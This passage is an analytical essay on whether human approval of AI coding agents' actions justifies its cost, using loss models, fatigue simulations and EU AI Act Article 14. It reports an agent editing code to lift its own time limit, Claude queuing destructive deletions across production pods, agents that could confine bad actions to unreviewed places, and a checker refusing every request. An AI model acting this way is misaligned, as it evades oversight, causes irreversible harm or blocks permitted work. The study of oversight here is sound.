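The Claude Code row covers only 24 bad actions. Under the original requests, the check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 in three rounds.

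Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 because the system blocked far more of everything, rather than because its sensitivity improved. The model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 good actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

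Some misses remained even with the scope stated. In one run, Codex's check rated 30 bad actions low on authorisation and medium on risk. It approved 16 of them, nearly always citing their small scale or reversibility. Yang and colleagues count these approvals as errors because the actions were unauthorised. A reviewer who minimised expected loss might also approve a probably unauthorised action if L was small enough compared with B. Whether Codex was wrong depends on whether the organisation wants its scope rules enforced absolutely or weighed against the loss from blocking an action.

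These results suggest having the person state a task's scope before the agent starts, instead of reviewing its commands. The 6 catches in 116 came from people who looked at commands after an agent had proposed them. In Yang and colleagues' study, stating the scope beforehand changed the agent's behaviour as well as the check's. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action, so the base rate of such actions fell too. Real users would do less well, since the researchers took their statements from the benchmark's own answers, which made them complete and correct. But if writing down the scope takes half a minute, that is only about as long as four approvals at the eight seconds Yan's participants spent on each decision.

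## The argument for removing review, and objections to it

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check, instead of the user, the default reviewer of Claude Code's actions on its individual and team plans. The general argument for taking a person out of an approval step has six premises:

1. Compared with the best policy that does without her, the reviewer prevents less loss than her false alarms and her time cost.
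2. The organisation knows p, L and B well enough to say so.
3. Expected loss is the right standard for choosing a policy.
4. The review does nothing useful except detect bad actions.
5. No affordable improvement would make the review worthwhile.
6. H and F do not depend on how many actions the reviewer sees, or which ones.

If all six are true, the organisation should approve everything, block everything or use an automated check.

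An earlier example satisfies the first premise. In it, one action in a thousand is bad, L is $1,000, B is $10 and the reviewer's d' is 1. Approving everything costs $1.00 per action and blocking everything costs $9.99. With her best criterion, the reviewer saves one cent per action, but a 20-second review costs 50 cents.

### Premise 1: the review costs more than it saves

Anthropic's case for auto mode rests mainly on this premise and on the experiment in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The case also draws on usage data that do not depend on the experiment. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some time turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. For those sessions, the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check.

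Anthropic's other evidence is less informative about reviewers. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attacks ten times each, hiding malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the check had almost nothing to stop. Anthropic also says that people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though those who chose it may already have been more productive.

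The agent's own user knows what she authorised, so she might catch bad actions that both the testers and the classifier would miss. An organisation therefore cannot use the testers' hit rate to prove that her review is not worthwhile, though this objection does not show that it is.

### Premise 2: the organisation knows p, L and B

The example treats every bad action as a $1,000 loss. Suppose instead that a small share of bad actions, such as leaking the customer database, cost $1 million each, and that the reviewer finds these just as hard to spot as the rest. The last column of the table shows the most she could save per action over the cheaper default, before subtracting the cost of her time.

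| Share of bad actions that cost $1 million | Average L | Approve-all | Block-all | Best gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1.00 | $9.99 | $0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,999 | $2.00 | $9.99 | $0.09 |
| 1 in 100 | $10,990 | $10.99 | $9.99 | $3.53 |
| 1 in 10 | $100,900 | $100.90 | $9.99 | $0.10 |

If one in a hundred bad actions is a disaster, a review that would otherwise have almost no value is worth more than two minutes of the reviewer's time, but if the rate is one in ten, the agent should not be taking these actions at all.

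An organisation will seldom be able to tell from experience which row is right. In the third row, one bad action in a hundred is a disaster, which is one in 100,000 of all actions. After 100,000 actions without a disaster, the organisation could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about three in 100,000, so it could not rule out that row. To show that disasters are rarer than one in a million actions, the rate in the second row, it would need about three million actions without one. That would take a team of twenty, each seeing 100 prompts per working day, six years, and the agent would have changed many times by then.

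Uncertainty does not automatically favour review, however, because a manager can average L over the rows she considers possible. If she thinks the first and third rows are equally likely, L averages $5,995 and the review is worth $1.41, which is more than its 50-cent cost. If she gives the third row only a 10% chance, L averages $1,999 and the review is worth nine cents, which is less than it costs. The premise requires only that every reasonable estimate leads to the same decision.

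The organisation can also reduce L instead of estimating it. Blocking the agent's access to the customer database would return the example to its first row, and would probably cost less than reviewing every action.

Some work cannot be isolated in this way. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units in which cloud software runs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode stopped it, but Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A very large L makes each extra catch more valuable, so this advice is sound if the reviewer knows the production system well enough to notice what the classifier misses.

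### Premise 3: expected loss is the right standard

Minimising expected loss requires assigning a loss to each kind of mistake, and people may find it easier to agree on a tolerable error rate. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that, when sorting patients by severity, these losses can be harder to choose and interpret than an upper limit on errors.

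The alternative is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes a version that sets a cap on the miss rate and, among the detectors that meet it, picks the one with the fewest false alarms. The best detector still rejects when the likelihood ratio is high enough, but the cap determines the threshold, which does not depend on p, L or B.

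Suppose the organisation in the example caps misses at 10%. Approving everything would break the cap because it misses every bad action. To meet the cap, the reviewer with d' = 1 must lower her criterion to −0.78, which means stopping 61% of good actions. The expected loss is $6.20 per action before counting her time, compared with $1.00 for approving everything. A reviewer with d' = 3 can meet the same cap by stopping 4% of good actions, for an expected loss of 53 cents.

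A cap implies how serious a miss is, even though nobody has to state it. The weaker reviewer's criterion would minimise expected loss only if L were about 2,200 times B, and the stronger reviewer's only if L were about 520 times B, so the same cap implies that a miss is about four times as serious when the weaker reviewer is on duty. The cap also doesn't change with the base rate. If bad actions became ten times rarer, the weaker reviewer would still have to stop 61% of the good ones. In Turan's test set, a cap of zero meant escalating nearly every safe action.

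*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data where one class is rare, points out that a detector tuned to meet a cap exactly on a sample has a real chance of exceeding it in use. The organisation would have to aim below its cap, which means more false alarms.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss standards other than expected value, such as minimax regret, which needs no probabilities. The regret of a policy in a given scenario is its loss minus the loss of the best available policy in that scenario. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The next table gives the regrets per action when the reviewer with d' = 1 keeps her criterion at the midpoint and each review costs 50 cents.

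| Share of bad actions that cost $1 million | Approve-all | Block-all | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | $8.99 | $2.89 |
| 1 in 100 | $4.02 | $3.02 | $0.00 |
| 1 in 10 | $90.91 | $0.00 | $24.72 |

If only the first two scenarios are considered, review has the smallest maximum regret, $2.89, and is therefore chosen. It would be chosen even if the second scenario were very unlikely, whereas by expected loss this review beats approve-all only if that scenario has a probability above 42%. Adding the third scenario changes the choice to block-all, so the result depends on which scenarios are included.

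Worst-case rules are easier to defend for a loss that would destroy the organisation, because it would not survive to offset that loss with later savings. Expected loss is the better guide for thousands of routine actions with limited losses, because the average loss per action will be close to the expected loss.

### Premise 4: review only detects

The review in the example costs 49 cents more per action than it saves, so any other benefits would have to be worth at least that much to justify keeping it. The main possible benefits are accountability, deterrence, learning about the agent and compliance with the law.

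Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight but name accountability, human autonomy and liability as other possible aims. They argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The first three are enough to make her morally responsible. A reviewer who sees only `make clean` lacks the knowledge, so her approval doesn't make anyone morally responsible, even though she can be blamed for the result.

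Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, use the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who can be blamed for harm more easily than they can prevent it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives an example of people who lacked the necessary power. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. An organisation that wants accountability could instead name the person who decides which actions run unreviewed, and give that person the records and authority to change the decision.

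Deterrence is harder to dismiss, because it lowers p and would not show in H or F. Suppose p is 0.1% only because developers train the agent on reviewers' rejections. Review would then look useless because the base rate is low, even though review is what keeps it low. If p would return to 1% without review, approving everything would eventually cost $10 per action instead of $1.00.

Training on reviewers' decisions can also do harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, developers count those approvals as success, and agents learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. An agent that could predict what its reviewer was unlikely to inspect could also confine its bad actions to those places. Unpredictable spot checks would preserve some deterrence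 while taking a fraction of the time needed to review everything, and an expert with time to investigate would give the agent better feedback than a hurried approver.

An organisation can also use review to learn how far to trust its agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action as agents' chains of actions grow longer, and recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. Ordinary approvals are poor evidence of reliability, so it is better to investigate a random sample carefully. If none of 300 randomly chosen actions is bad, the organisation can be 95% confident that p is below 1%. Investigating each of the 300 for five minutes costs $2,250, while reviewing each of 100,000 actions for 20 seconds costs $50,000.

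Such an investigation has to cover how the agent worked as well as what it produced. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who checked only the final result could have missed this. However, audits happen after the actions they examine, so they can replace the learning that review provides but cannot prevent those actions.

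#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law can require human oversight regardless of the expected loss. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. The list would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but usually not one that tidies a code repository.

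These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains. Work from before the change, such as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), gives August 2026 as the start date.

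The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

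Legal commentary mostly supports this reading. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer under Article 14 must be able to intervene but need not take part in every decision, and that rubber-stamping is not oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* says that pausing for approval before high-risk actions is a direct way to comply, but that sending every action to a person would defeat the Article's purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes matching the type of oversight to each action, from an audit afterwards to approval beforehand.

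A reviewer who cannot tell good actions from bad would do little to satisfy a duty of effective oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites draft European Commission guidelines under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. The Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whether good oversight is achievable is less clear. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a degree of control that is hard to establish over agents. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act does too little about the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance because it focuses on providers.

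The premise is therefore false for an organisation with such a duty, but the duty rarely determines whether to keep a particular prompt. Among the policies that comply, the organisation should look for the one with the lowest expected loss. It should also check other laws. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that the wording of Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which already applies, seems to call for a person within the decision chain itself.

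### Premise 5: nobody can improve the reviewer cheaply enough

A reviewer can improve by moving her criterion or by raising her d', and the value of each depends on how far apart the defaults are. The table assumes a reviewer with d' = 0.8 and a criterion of 1.5, close to the values estimated for Anthropic's testers using a borrowed false-alarm rate. It also assumes that one action in a thousand is bad and that B is $10. It shows her gain per action over approving everything, before the cost of her time.

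| Change | L = $1,000 | L = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.15 | $1.07 |
| Move the criterion to its best value | $0.00 | $3.11 |
| Raise d' to 2 and keep the criterion | $0.25 | $3.02 |
| Do both | $0.28 | $6.83 |

When L is $10,000, the two defaults cost almost the same, and moving the criterion is worth about as much as more than doubling her d'. Moving the criterion may also be much cheaper, since it could start with telling her how common and costly bad actions are, though people rarely adjust their criterion far enough. When L is $1,000, moving the criterion at best makes her review as good as approving everything. Only raising d' helps, and that would have to cost less than 28 cents per action, including any extra reading time.

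Mitchell and colleagues make the broadest case for investing in reviewers. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation wears down the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. On this view, a low hit rate is partly the result of developers and employers designing the job badly, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed fact about people.

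Their remedies would affect different parts of the model. Showing a completed piece of work as one set of changes lets a reviewer judge related actions together, which could raise d' and reduce k, the cost of each review. Asking her to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation guards against anchoring but increases k. A reviewer who misses a planted error can be given a break or a different task. Regular practice without AI maintains the knowledge that d' depends on. They would also remove productivity targets that penalise scrutiny, and would not let anyone who benefits from an approval act as the reviewer.

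Mitchell and colleagues address several objections. One is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is already running, whereas a search engine returns results for her to judge. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and do nothing about fatigue or a reviewer's lack of expertise. They acknowledge that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

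The reasons for trying these remedies are stronger than the evidence that they are worth the effort. Mitchell and colleagues draw largely on evidence from other kinds of automation, studies of writing and chatbots, and developers' own accounts, and they do not estimate how much any remedy would raise the hit rate at an approval step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. An organisation could test a remedy by planting bad actions before and after introducing it and comparing the hit rates.

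Narrowing the review is often the cheapest improvement. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 file reads and ten $5,000 invoices a day, with the costs given earlier, and Elena reviews them all. Reviewing a read loses 51 cents compared with approving it automatically, and reviewing an invoice saves $17.41, so the organisation loses about $333 a day. If she reviewed only the invoices, it would gain $174 a day, and she would spend half an hour on reviews instead of six hours.

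*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar division. Low-risk reads are allowed and logged, medium-risk operations are checked automatically on the server, and payments, deletions, deployments, permission changes and messages to outsiders need the owner's approval. The paper argues that prompts stay meaningful only if they are reserved for consequential actions, but treats the right number of prompts as an unsolved problem. Consequence alone is an imperfect guide to what needs review, because blocking the shared-branch deletions had a lower expected loss than having anyone review them.

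### Premise 6: the rates do not depend on the policy

Narrowing the review could also change H and F. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who tires. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity of C reviews. Each review after that lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. The guard selects which of 125 mostly difficult actions she reviews.

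| Capacity C | Share escalated at the best setting | Dangerous actions that run at the best setting | Dangerous actions that run if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action was worse than sending about two-thirds of them. Turan also simulated an attacker who tries to exhaust the reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack had a 40% chance of success when it used 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack did not begin to work until it used about 100 harmless actions.

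Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind these results and emphasises that they are not findings about people. The best evidence from people comes from Anthropic's testers, whose hit rate fell from 17% to 5% as prompts mounted, but this comparison is between different testers and lacks false-alarm rates. If the false-alarm rate was 3% throughout and one action in a thousand was bad, a free review early in a session would be better than approving everything when L exceeded about 180 times B. After 50 prompts, L would have to exceed about 600 times B. If L was 300 times B, review by the same people would therefore help early in a session but do harm after 50 prompts.

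A low hit rate when prompts are very frequent is therefore weak evidence against asking rarely. But asking rarely also has risks. Passi and Singh warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent, and Mitchell and colleagues expect skills to fade when people seldom do the underlying work. Fewer prompts might raise H within a day but lower it over a year.

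An organisation that wants to review only payments should therefore measure H and F while its reviewers see only payments, and measure them again some months later. Rates measured under the old policy could be too high or too low.
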